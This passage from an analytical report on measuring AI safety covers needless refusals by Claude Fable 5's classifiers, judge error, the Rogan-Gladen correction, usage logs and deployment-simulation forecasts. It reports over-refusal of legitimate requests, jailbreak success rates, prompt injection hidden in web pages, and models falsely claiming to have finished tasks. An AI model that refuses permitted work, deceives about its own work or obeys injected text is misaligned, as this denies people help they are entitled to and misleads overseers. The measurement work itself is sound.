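Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has an extended version of these classifiers. When they flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or one that looks like an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw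 Fable 5 hand over to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its benchmark index.

These figures count different things:

| Source of the requests | Rate | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU chemistry | 1.5% | Wrongly flagged questions, 2025 classifiers | Exam questions |
| GPQA chemistry | 26% | Wrongly flagged questions, 2025 classifiers | Exam questions |
| Artificial Analysis's index | About 8% | Handovers from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 | Benchmark tasks |
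| Early use of Fable 5 | Under 5% | All triggers, whether justified or not | Sessions |

The 5% and the 8% can't be compared directly, because a session can contain many requests. If each session has ten requests, safeguards that trigger in 5% of sessions could be flagging anywhere from 0.5% of requests (one in each affected session) to 5% (all ten). The 8% benchmark rate would then be between 1.6 and 16 times the rate per request in use, assuming that a benchmark task is comparable to one request.

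We also don't know what share of the triggers were needless. Anthropic said at launch that it had tuned the safeguards cautiously and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. For the time being, it was sending most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic rewrote the rules its biology classifier follows, which cut biology-related handovers by about 85%. If users asked for the same things before and after the change, and the new classifier follows its rules well, most of the earlier handovers were unnecessary by Anthropic's revised standard. But 85% is the reduction in all biology handovers, so it can't be used as a false-positive rate.

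In its card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block. By that definition, blocking a student's question about cell division isn't a false positive if the developer has decided to block most of biology, although the student would reasonably call it over-refusal. According to the card, Fable 5.1's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

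Triggering a safeguard doesn't always have the same consequences, either. In Anthropic's own apps, the user gets an answer from a weaker model and a notice about the switch. Through the API, the same flag produced a refusal unless the customer had enabled the handover. For some requests about developing advanced AI, Fable 5 at first had safeguards that users couldn't see. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi quotes Anthropic as explaining that invisible safeguards could be narrower and cause very few false positives, and as admitting that using them had been "the wrong tradeoff". Users are unlikely to report a needless restriction they can't see, so complaints would be a poor measure of how common such restrictions are.

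### How a 30% refusal rate becomes 0.17%

A high refusal rate on a benchmark can be consistent with a very low one in use. Imagine a million harmless requests, 0.5% of which are borderline, meaning that they look somewhat like harmful ones. The model refuses 30% of the borderline requests and 0.02% of the rest. (All these numbers are invented.)

| | Requests | Refusal rate | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
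| Borderline | 5,000 | 30% | 1,500 |
| All others | 995,000 | 0.02% | 199 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 0.17% | 1,699 |

A benchmark made only of borderline requests would show a needless refusal rate of 30%, about 177 times the overall rate. But those requests account for 88% of needless refusals, so they are the right ones to test.

The overall refusal rate on harmless requests depends heavily on how common borderline requests are. The rate would be 0.05% if borderline requests made up 0.1% of harmless traffic, and 0.62% if they made up 2%.

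The overall refusal rate can also hide a serious decline. If the model started refusing 60% of borderline requests, the overall rate would rise from 0.17% to 0.32%, and a developer could still say that the model answers more than 99.6% of harmless requests.

### Who sends the borderline requests

Borderline requests may matter more than their share of traffic suggests, because many of them come from nurses, researchers and people in distress. With the invented numbers, the average refusal rate is 0.17%, but someone who sends ten borderline requests has a 97% chance of at least one refusal, if refusals are independent, compared with 0.2% for someone who sends ten ordinary ones.

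Each refusal may also harm these users more. The patient with ten days of pills left has more to lose from a refusal than someone who wants a joke about an inbox. Weidener and colleagues point out that when a model runs a chain of research steps, a refusal at any step stops the whole chain. If each step had a 5% chance of refusal, a ten-step job would fail about 40% of the time. So a developer should report the refusal rate on borderline requests separately, preferably by type of user, rather than only an average over all traffic.

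The benchmark rates may still be inaccurate for these groups. Mixtral generated the OR-Bench prompts, whereas a nurse's real question about a lethal dose may mention a ward, a patient and a reason, making it easier to recognise as harmless. The real question may also be blunter than anything in the benchmark. A 30% refusal rate on artificial prompts could therefore overstate or understate the rate for nurses.

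Caution is also most likely to prevent harm on borderline requests. Constantin reports Anthropic's argument that people with bad intentions disguise dangerous biology requests as ordinary research. Suppose 50 disguised harmful requests accompany the 5,000 harmless borderline ones, and the model can't tell them apart, so it refuses 30% of both. If it answered them all, it would avoid 1,500 needless refusals but give 15 more harmful answers, or one for every 100 needless refusals avoided. Many people would accept that tradeoff for questions about medicine doses, where a harmful answer might add little to what is printed on a leaflet, but hardly anyone would accept it for help with making a virus spread more easily.

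## Label studies of judge error when failures are rare

A measured failure rate depends on the judge as well as on the requests. On production traffic the judge almost has to be a language model, because nobody can read millions of conversations. It misses some real failures and flags some good replies by mistake. The mistaken flags hardly matter on a curated set where failures are common, but on production traffic, where failures are rare, they can outnumber the real failures.

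### How judge errors change a rate

Let TPR be the judge's true-positive rate, the share of real failures that it flags, and FPR its false-positive rate, the share of good replies that it flags. If a model really fails with probability $\alpha$, the judge will on average report

$$\text{measured rate} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still make one look safer when both fail equally often. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each fail half the time and the judge labels about 80% of each system's replies correctly. Its labels nevertheless give an attack success rate of 60% for one system and 46% for the other. This happens if the judge flags 90% of real failures and 30% of good replies from the first system, but 76% and 16% from the second.

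In one jailbreak study, two judges often mistook a safe behaviour peculiar to Claude 2.1 for a harmful one. A rule-based judge gave one attack a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge built on ChatGPT gave rates of 64% and 36%, which reversed which model appeared more vulnerable.

### An audit with 6,642 human labels

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (ICML, 2026) compares automated judges with human labellers. The researchers used 100 harmful requests from HarmBench to test five attacks on four open models. A StrongREJECT judge scored the outputs, and people labelled only those it had flagged as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 outputs, and workers from the company Labelbox labelled 4,272. Labels ranged from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and 3 or more counted as harmful, even if the model's instructions wouldn't have worked. The researchers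 reviewed 90 of the Labelbox assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

People found 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged outputs harmful, or 22%. (The paper's text gives 78% as the harmful share, but it also says that the number of outputs falls as the harm score rises, which fits the counts.)

The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these outputs, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On responses to unaltered requests, the accuracy of HarmBench's own classifier ranged from 45% for Llama 3.1 8B to 58% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Performance also varied with the attack. On Llama's outputs, the chance that a judge called JailJudge scored a random harmful output above a random harmless one was 0.64 for Greedy Coordinate Gradient. It was 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, for a version of that attack that uses a judge's feedback to improve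 its prompts. Changing the judge's threshold for "harmful" can't fix this, because its scores barely separate harmful outputs from harmless ones.

These poor results come from an unusually hard sample. The audit included only outputs that StrongREJECT flagged, which excluded nearly all the plain refusals, the easiest outputs to judge. If a judge is right about all of 9,000 plain refusals and half of 1,000 outputs like those in the audit, its overall accuracy is 95%. Its verdicts could therefore closely match human labels when its developers validate it, yet be no more accurate than chance on the outputs that determine an attack's success rate. The audit also can't show how many real failures StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the outputs it didn't flag.

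Judge errors particularly inflate the measured success rates of attacks that make many attempts, such as Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a request. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged outputs that people found harmful.

That correction is right if each request has one flagged output, but it discounts too much if a request has several. If 22% of flags are real failures and the errors are independent, there is a 71% chance that at least one of five flagged outputs is a real failure. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged outputs per request rather than stopping at the first.

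Adding judges didn't solve the problem, because the judges often made the same mistakes. On some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were mostly wrong. Keeping only the 41 requests that the judges handled best raised their average accuracy to 70%, but a set of requests chosen because they are easy to judge is even less likely to resemble what users ask.

### Twenty failures in 100,000

Now take a much better judge, which catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags only 0.1% of good replies. These invented figures show what it reports for every 100,000 replies:

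| | Curated set | Production traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 20,000 | 20 |
| Real failures flagged | 18,000 | 18 |
| Good replies flagged | 80 | 100 |
| Total reported | 18,080 | 118 |
| Share of flags that are real | 99.6% | 15% |

On the curated set, the judge reports a failure rate of about 18% when the real rate is 20%, and nearly every flag is correct. On traffic, it reports almost six times the real rate, and 85% of its flags are wrong. A medical test loses predictive value in the same way when the disease is rare. With these error rates, the judge understates failure rates above about 1% and overstates lower ones.

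The reported rate also changes little when the model improves. If a new model halved the real failures from 20 to 10, the reported rate would fall only from 118 to 109. If the new model's style also raised the judge's false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.12%, the reported rate would rise to about 129 despite the improvement.

Social media companies have the same difficulty. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, by Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), describes how Pinterest uses a language model to estimate the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. They calculate that if the real share is 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* warns that when the conversations being measured are this rare, small differences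 in measurement can change the reported numbers significantly.

Real judges can have false-positive rates far below 0.1%. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI's model graders labelled about 0.1 to 110 per 100,000 assistant turns in production as disallowed content, depending on the category. A judge that wrongly flagged 0.1% of good replies would report at least 100 per 100,000 in every category, so most of these graders must do better. A low reported rate limits how many false positives there can be, but most of the flags in a category reported at 10 per 100,000 could still be mistakes.

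### Subtracting the expected errors

If the judge's error rates are known, one can solve the formula for the real failure rate:

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{\text{measured rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. On the example traffic, it subtracts 100 from 118 and divides the remaining 18 by about 0.9, which gives the correct answer of 20.

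The result depends heavily on the assumed false-positive rate. The judge reports 118 per 100,000 in every row below, and its real false-positive rate is 0.10%.

| Assumed FPR | Estimated failures per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.08% | 42 |
| 0.10% | 20 |
| 0.12% | −2 |

An error of 0.02 percentage points in the judge's false-positive rate doubles the estimate or makes it negative. An error in the true-positive rate changes the estimate much less. For example, assuming 80% instead of 90% raises it from 20 to 22.5 per 100,000.

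A rate cannot be negative, so a negative estimate shows that something is wrong. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that no real rate could have produced the observed result under the assumed error rates. The estimate of 42 is also badly wrong, but it looks plausible.

In their worked example, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The correction reduces this to 2.4%, but it relies on a specificity of 97% from a validation study with only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive. The corrected estimate has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate itself.

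A bigger survey doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from a small validation study. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) discusses a Spanish Covid survey of 61,075 people, about 5% of whom tested positive. The test's estimated specificity was 100%, with an interval down to 96.5%. Using the estimated sensitivity of 82%, the corrected prevalence is about 6% if specificity is 100% and about 2% if it is 96.5%. Running a model judge over ten million conversations instead of one million would leave the same kind of uncertainty if the validation study stayed small.

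To estimate the example judge's false-positive rate to within 10 per 100,000 with 95% confidence, a developer would need people to check about 380,000 good replies.

### Checking flagged and unflagged replies

Having people read only the replies the judge flagged takes much less work. In a million replies like those in the example, the judge flags about 1,180, and careful readers would find that about 180 are real failures. That gives about 18 confirmed failures per 100,000 replies, and getting this figure doesn't require knowing the judge's false-positive rate.

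The 20 failures per million that the judge missed are harder to find. If people read 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged replies and find no failures, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, only a rate above about 1,000 per million. Ruling out a rate above 100 per million would take about 30,000 replies. People can get a more precise estimate from the same number of replies by reading more of those the judge scored as most suspicious, as long as the estimate corrects for the uneven sampling.

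Another option is to estimate the judge's true-positive rate by running it on known failures, such as those a red team has collected. If the judge catches 90% of them, dividing the 18 confirmed failures by 0.9 gives an estimated total of 20. A curated set contains plenty of failures, but they may be easier to recognise than those in traffic. If the judge caught only half of the failures in traffic, 18 confirmed failures would mean 36 real ones.

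Of a judge's error rates, the false-positive rate most needs checking on traffic, where it could be higher or lower than on a test set. Most users ask for things like recipes and code, which a judge would hardly ever flag. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of good replies to borderline requests and no others, and borderline requests make up 0.5% of traffic, it produces 25 false positives per 100,000 replies. Applying the 5% rate from borderline prompts to all traffic would predict 5,000. But traffic also contains kinds of reply missing from the test set, and a judge that misreads one common kind could produce more false positives than its validation suggested.

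Dobi and colleagues therefore estimate their labeller's error rates on random subsamples of the content they use to measure prevalence. They normally publish the uncorrected rate, but apply the Rogan–Gladen correction once the false-positive rate reaches roughly a tenth of the reported rate. In the example, the false-positive rate is 85% of the reported rate, so the correction would apply.

Human checkers also make mistakes. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping and Caplin, 2026) discusses the prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of positives when positives are rare. This applies to a person reading thousands of unflagged replies, nearly all of them fine. The paper's proposed remedies include adjusting how often positives appear among the practice cases on which labellers get feedback, and asking labellers for probabilities instead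 of yes-or-no answers.

Human reviewers can produce false positives too. A reviewer who wrongly marks one good reply in a thousand as a failure would report 100 false failures per 100,000 unflagged replies, so a second person should confirm each reported failure. At Pinterest, a majority vote of three human reviewers agreed measurably better with experts than a single reviewer did.

### Correcting a rate with a small human-labelled sample

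*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts the Rogan–Gladen correction to model judges. People and the judge both label a small calibration sample. The procedure uses this sample to estimate the judge's two error rates, corrects the reported rate, and calculates a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty from both the test data and the calibration sample. It starts with a pilot of about ten labels of each kind, then divides the remaining labels between the two kinds to make the interval as short as possible.

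Label studies work well when failures are common. For a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity that reports a failure rate of 30%, about 200 human labels give an interval narrower than 10 percentage points. But in the traffic example, the real failure rate is only 20 per 100,000, and 10 percentage points is 500 times that. Even with 1,000 human-checked good replies, uncertainty about the judge's false-positive rate alone would contribute a standard error of about 100 per 100,000.

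*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, keeping the error rates within ranges that the human labels make plausible. It also restricts the failure rate to between 0 and 1, so the estimate can't be negative. A version that treats replies separately according to the judge's confidence reduced mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gain is useful, but labelling about 40% more replies would achieve the same if the error is mostly random. The method can't replace the hundreds of thousands of checks that rare failures may require.

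Labelling a new calibration sample for every model is expensive, but reusing one can make comparisons between models less accurate. The two systems in the earlier example both fail half the time, but the judge scored them at 60% and 46%. If an evaluator measures the judge's errors on the first system and uses them to correct both scores, the first system's rate becomes 50%, which is right, but the second's falls to 27%. The gap between them, which should be zero, grows from 14 percentage points to 23.

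*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this problem in real data, where judges marked two models' answers to exam questions. In biology, one judge's Youden's J was 0.09 on Gemma 3 12B's answers and 0.38 on Qwen 2.5 7B's. In one biology comparison, a correction that used the same calibration sample for both models confidently favoured the wrong one. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before trusting a shared correction, so every model needs some human labels even if the correction is shared.

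## Usage logs from deployed models

Applying a model's failure rates to production traffic requires knowing the share of real requests in each group, the $w_k$ in the weighted sum. Developers can estimate these shares from their own logs. Everyone else relies on developers' published statistics and a few public collections of conversations. These sources describe ordinary use in some detail but give only rough figures for harmful requests.

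### What people ask ChatGPT

OpenAI publishes monthly statistics on ChatGPT use, called Signals. The October 2026 release covers July 2024 to September 2026 and uses a language model to sort a million messages a month by topic. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that practical guidance, which includes tutoring and health questions, made up 28.1% of messages in September 2026. Writing made up 21.4%, images and other media 8.8%, and help with programming, mathematics and data analysis 4.6%. *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) reports that requests for information made up about another fifth.

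These shares change quickly. Technical help made up 13.5% of messages in July 2024, almost three times its share in September 2026, so a test weighted by the July 2024 shares would give it too much weight for the later month. Some of the drop may come from programmers moving to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which Signals leaves out.

Signals has no label for harmful requests. A request for a phishing email would count as writing, as would a request for a wedding speech. OpenAI also rounds shares to three decimal places, according to its guide to the first release, so a category with one message in 10,000 would appear as zero. The topic shares can help weight a test of needless refusals, for instance by showing how common health questions are, but they can't supply weights for a red-team set.

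### Messages, conversations and users

Signals grew out of "How People Use ChatGPT", a study OpenAI published with outside economists in 2025. The study used 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and July 2025, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI. One of the study's co-authors writes in the newsletter forklightning that the researchers labelled the messages with GPT-5.

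The study drew conversations at random and then picked a message from each, whereas Signals draws messages directly. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* notes that this difference changes some of the reported shares. In an invented log, 90 people each send one message asking for a recipe, and two people hold ten role-play conversations between them, with 20 messages in each. Role-play could then make up about 10% of a sample drawn by the study's method and about 69% of one drawn by Signals' method.

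| | Messages | Conversations | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Role-play | 200 | 10 | 2 |
| Role-play as a share of the total | 69% | 10% | 2% |

All three percentages are correct. Weighting by messages suits an estimate of failures per 100,000 assistant turns, but an operator who wants to know how many people a failure could affect needs the share of users.

### Public logs

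For *WildChat* (2024), researchers gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to collect their conversations anonymously. They gathered a million conversations with over 2.5 million turns, and have since released a larger version. Ai2, the research institute that hosts the data, warns that the users were mostly developers and others connected to the IT sector, because the chatbot ran on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. It adds that anonymity may have encouraged conversations people would avoid on a service that requires registration.

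Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared the larger version of WildChat with logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, using GPT-4o-mini to label both. The Copilot logs cover April to September 2024, and the WildChat conversations predate September 2024. Among people active on ten days or fewer, programming accounted for 14.5% of conversations in WildChat and 5.1% in Copilot, creative writing for 21.6% in WildChat and 3.5% in Copilot, and travel for 0.6% in WildChat and 3.2% in Copilot. Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that WildChat doesn't represent typical use. The Copilot logs may not either, because Copilot was attached to a search engine and about half or more of its conversations were simple factual lookups.

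A few sources can supply much of a public log. Hicke and Tomlinson dropped 3,099 internet addresses from WildChat to remove shared networks and unusually heavy users. These were fewer than 0.2% of the addresses but accounted for 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the total. In the later months, people sent huge numbers of prompts from identical templates for tasks such as translation, apparently using the free chatbot as a programming interface. *WildVis* (2024), which describes a tool for browsing these logs, found a distinct cluster of requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

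OpenAI's researchers didn't read ChatGPT users' messages for Signals, so they checked their topic classifier against human labels on WildChat conversations. Because WildChat's users are unusual, the classifier's accuracy on ChatGPT traffic could differ.

### Flagged conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M

The other widely used log, *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), is older. It contains a million conversations with 25 models, collected between April and August 2023 from about 210,000 internet addresses. People used a free website to chat with one model or compare two. Conversations average two turns, and prompts average 70 tokens (roughly 50 words). To find the topics, Zheng and colleagues grouped prompts from 100,000 English conversations into 20 clusters and had GPT-4 summarize each one. Most of the prompts concerned coding and software, and three clusters covered unsafe topics.

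OpenAI's moderation tool flagged at least one message in 5.4% of the conversations, most often for sexual content. This figure is a share of conversations, not of harmful messages. If the flagged conversations were of average length, with two prompts and two replies, the share of messages flagged could be anywhere from 1.4% to 5.4%. Zheng and colleagues also found many harmful conversations that the tool had missed.

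*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the conversations as evaluation sessions in which users probe models, and finds that adversarial and explicit prompts tend to come early in a session. So even a log of real users can contain a good deal of amateur red-teaming.

The choice of log can change an estimate considerably. Yu and colleagues used the share of each request type in WildChat to estimate that Claude 3 Haiku would fail on 11 self-harm requests and 69 hate requests per million queries. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, the moderation tool flagged 0.09% of conversations for self-harm and 0.36% for hate. With those shares, the same failure rates give 19 and 176 failures per million, though the categories don't match exactly.

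Zheng and colleagues also made a small curated set from the log by taking the top five jailbreak attempts for each of ten models, which allows a rough comparison between selected attempts and everything users sent. In the log, they counted a conversation as an attempt if the tool flagged a user's message, and as a success if it flagged a reply.

| Model | Attempts, as a share of conversations | Successes per 100 attempts | Successes, as a share of conversations | Success rate on the 50 selected attempts |
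|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 2.8% | 6 | 0.2% | 16% |
| Claude 2 | 3.5% | 23 | 0.8% | 18% |
| GPT-4 | 5.0% | 30 | 1.5% | 34% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.3% | 54 | 1.2% | 34% |
| Alpaca 13B | 4.9% | 69 | 3.4% | 74% |

Llama 2 is the safest of these models and Alpaca the least safe in both the curated set and the log. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tie on the curated set, but in the log, attempts succeeded almost twice as often against GPT-3.5. GPT-4 still had slightly more successful attempts per conversation, because its users sent flagged messages about twice as often. The difference in successful attempts per conversation is small enough to be chance, but it shows that a model that handles harmful requests better can still have as many successful attempts per conversation if it receives more of these requests.

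The comparison is crude because a flagged message may be an ordinary explicit request rather than a jailbreak, and users may have sent different messages to different models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* points out that using one moderation tool throughout removes one source of bias between models. The tool may still be less accurate on some models' replies.

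The share of flagged conversations can also vary greatly with the model users choose. The tool flagged user messages in 3.2% of conversations with Vicuna 13B, the site's default model, and in 22.8% of those with the larger Vicuna 33B. Zheng and colleagues didn't remove duplicate prompts, so a few persistent users or scripts could account for much of the gap. Either way, a share measured on one model's users may be badly wrong for another's.

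### Signs of a mental-health crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates what share of users and messages show signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal thinking, or unhealthy emotional reliance on the chatbot. It also reports how the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5 performed on deliberately difficult test sets.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
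|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Failure rate on the hard set, August version | 73% | 23% | 50% |
| Failure rate on the hard set, October version | 8% | 9% | 3% |
| Fall in failures on the hard set | 89% | 61% | 94% |
| Estimated fall in production traffic | 65% | 65% | About 80% |

The 73% failure rate and the 0.01% share of messages measure different things. The August version failed on 73% of the difficult mental-health conversations that OpenAI had selected, which is not its failure rate across all conversations with people in crisis. The share of messages is small, but with the 700 million weekly users reported in the 2025 usage study, 0.07% of users is about 490,000 people a week.

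For psychosis or mania and for emotional reliance, the improvement was smaller in traffic than on the hard sets. OpenAI built these sets around cases that its existing models handled badly, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). That selection probably exaggerates the improvement, and OpenAI may also have worked hardest on the kinds of case in the sets. For suicide and self-harm, the two improvements were nearly equal, so a hard set doesn't always overstate the improvement in traffic.

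OpenAI reports how much failures fell in production but not the failure rate itself, so outsiders can't calculate how many people in crisis received a bad response. Multiplying the October failure rates by the message shares gives 0.8 failures per 100,000 messages for psychosis or mania, 4.5 for suicide and self-harm, and 0.9 for emotional reliance. These estimates are probably too high because OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to go wrong, but they could be too low if its classifiers miss many of the relevant messages.

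Clinicians found that the October version gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o, an older model, in difficult conversations. They agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so whether some responses count as failures depends on the clinician.

The user shares are larger than the message shares because one message is enough to count a user for the week. If people showing signs of psychosis or mania send as many messages as everyone else, about one in seven of their messages shows those signs (0.01% divided by 0.07%). The same division doesn't work for suicide, because OpenAI's user figure covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while its message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Yu and colleagues also report 0.05% for self-harm requests in WildChat, but that is a share of conversations, and a person can express despair without requesting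 anything harmful.

### Random samples on social media platforms

Social media companies measured rare violations in ordinary traffic years before chatbots became popular. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) defines prevalence as the share of all content views that go to content that breaks the rules. To estimate it, the company samples content that people have seen and labels what breaks the rules. Facebook (2019) compares this to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air. A post's chance of entering the sample is proportional to the number of times people have seen it.

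Facebook also reports what share of the hate speech it removes its own systems found before anyone complained. By 2021 this was over 97%. But Facebook prefers to measure prevalence, because the 97% figure doesn't account for hate speech the company misses (Facebook, 2021). A company could find nearly everything it removes by itself and still leave most hate speech up.

YouTube measures its violative view rate, the percentage of views that go to videos breaking its rules. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021), a review that Google paid for, describes the method. A classifier scores videos by risk, and YouTube samples views at random within each risk group, taking extra from the riskier groups. Trained reviewers watch the sampled videos, and YouTube weights the results by each group's share of all views. In the first quarter of 2021, the rate was 0.18%, with a margin of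 error of 0.01 percentage points. Barnett found the sampling sound but didn't evaluate the reviewers' accuracy or have access to the underlying data. Google's *Transparency Report* says the rate will rise if YouTube prohibits new kinds of content.

A chatbot operator could do the same with replies instead of views. This would measure the production failure rate without a red-team set, and would count only failures that got past all the safeguards. But YouTube's rate is equivalent to 180 violative views per 100,000, and many model failures are much rarer. Barnett's calculations use a sample of 4,000 views a day, or about 364,000 a quarter. A simple random sample of that size would contain about 655 violative views, but the same number of replies from a model that failed once in 100,000 would contain only three or four failures.

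Privacy is another obstacle to human review. YouTube's reviewers can watch a public video, but a chatbot conversation may contain someone's medical history. Operators therefore have reason to use a model as the judge despite the false positives, as Pinterest does for the daily samples that Dobi and colleagues describe.

### Missing requests

Published logs omit many of the people and requests most relevant to safety. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only accounts that individuals manage, and it warns that business and technical uses are probably underrepresented. OpenAI also excludes users who opted out of having their messages used for training. For the first Signals release, it removed messages from people under 18 and from banned accounts. Excluding banned accounts removes some of the people most likely to have sent harmful requests, though it is reasonable in a study of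 how people use ChatGPT.

The effect of such omissions depends on how much the missing users differ from the rest. Suppose users who opt out send 10% of all messages, and their messages are harmful three times as often as everyone else's. The true share of harmful messages is then 1.2 times the logged share, a small error. If their messages are harmful 30 times as often, the true share is 3.9 times the logged share. Errors that large are plausible for deliberate misuse, because a few accounts can run a whole campaign.

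Logs of user messages can also miss attacks on agents, because the dangerous text may not come from the user. Suppose someone asks an agent to compare hotels, and it opens 50 web pages. If one page in 10,000 contains a hidden malicious instruction, about 0.5% of such requests would expose the agent to an attack, but a classifier run only on users' messages would label them all as travel. To measure this risk, an operator has to log the pages and files that the agent reads.

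Refusals also change what people ask. Some try again, which adds requests to the log, but others give up. Imagine 1,000 people who would each ask for something harmful ten times but stop at the first refusal. A model that refuses 90% of these requests will receive about 1,100 of them, while a model that refuses 10% will receive about 6,500. An operator who used the strict model's log to predict the lenient model's behavior would expect about 1,000 harmful answers, but the lenient model would give almost 5,900.

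Needless refusals can disappear from a log in the same way. If nurses learn that a chatbot won't discuss lethal doses, they will ask something else or use another product. The overall refusal rate will then fall even though the model is no more willing to help them.

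## Forecasts tested against production rates

The most direct way to find out whether a safety test predicts failures in use is to forecast how often a model will fail in production, release it and count the failures. Williams and colleagues did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, spanning the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They forecast GPT-5.4's rates before seeing the outcomes, and worked out afterwards what the same method would have predicted for earlier releases. They also made forecasts from a curated set of past failures, so the study shows how much the choice of prompts matters.

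### Replaying real conversations

The method is called deployment simulation, and has five steps.

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message and deletes the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in a setup as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of failure.
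4. The developer fixes the judge's instructions for each kind of failure. The share of replies that the judge flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the developer runs the same judge on the new model's real traffic and compares the two rates.

Suppose someone has exchanged several messages with GPT-5.2 about a novel and then asks for an explicit scene. GPT-5.4 receives the whole exchange, including GPT-5.2's earlier replies, and answers the last message. The judge labels only that answer. Because the messages are a random sample of use, each kind of request appears about as often as in real traffic, so there is no need to estimate the weights $w_k$. GPT-5.2 also classified replayed conversations as tests about as rarely as it did real ones.

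The replay covers one reply, so it leaves out how users would have reacted to the new model. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

The judge was GPT-5 Thinking, which checked for 20 kinds of failure. Eleven were types of disallowed content or harmful responses to vulnerable users, and most of the rest were forms of deception, such as claiming to have finished a task. The same judge produced both the forecast and the outcome, so some of its errors cancel out. If it wrongly flags 5 in every 100,000 replies, both rates are too high by that amount and the forecast still looks accurate. The study therefore tests whether a replay predicts the judge's results after release.

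The production data also covers only ordinary consumer chat. The researchers used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and anything from employees, business accounts, API customers or the coding agent Codex.

### Forecasting from past failures

The other forecast uses Challenging Prompts, a set of production conversations that OpenAI's models handled badly. OpenAI reports results on this set in its system cards and uses them in launch decisions. Both forecasts start from real users' messages, and the main difference is that Challenging Prompts was selected for failures instead of sampled at random.

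Challenging Prompts covers nine categories of disallowed content. To predict the direction of change from it, the researchers checked whether the new model failed on a larger or smaller share of the set than its predecessor. To predict it from deployment simulation, they compared the two models' simulated rates. A constant bias in the simulation affects both rates equally, which is an advantage over comparing a simulated rate with a real one.

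Nine categories and three releases give 27 predictions. The first three rows below follow the study's scoring. The last row applies the same 1.5-fold threshold to the published forecasts instead of the outcomes.

| Correct predictions of direction | Deployment simulation | Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |
| Production rate changed at least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
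| Production rate changed less than that | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
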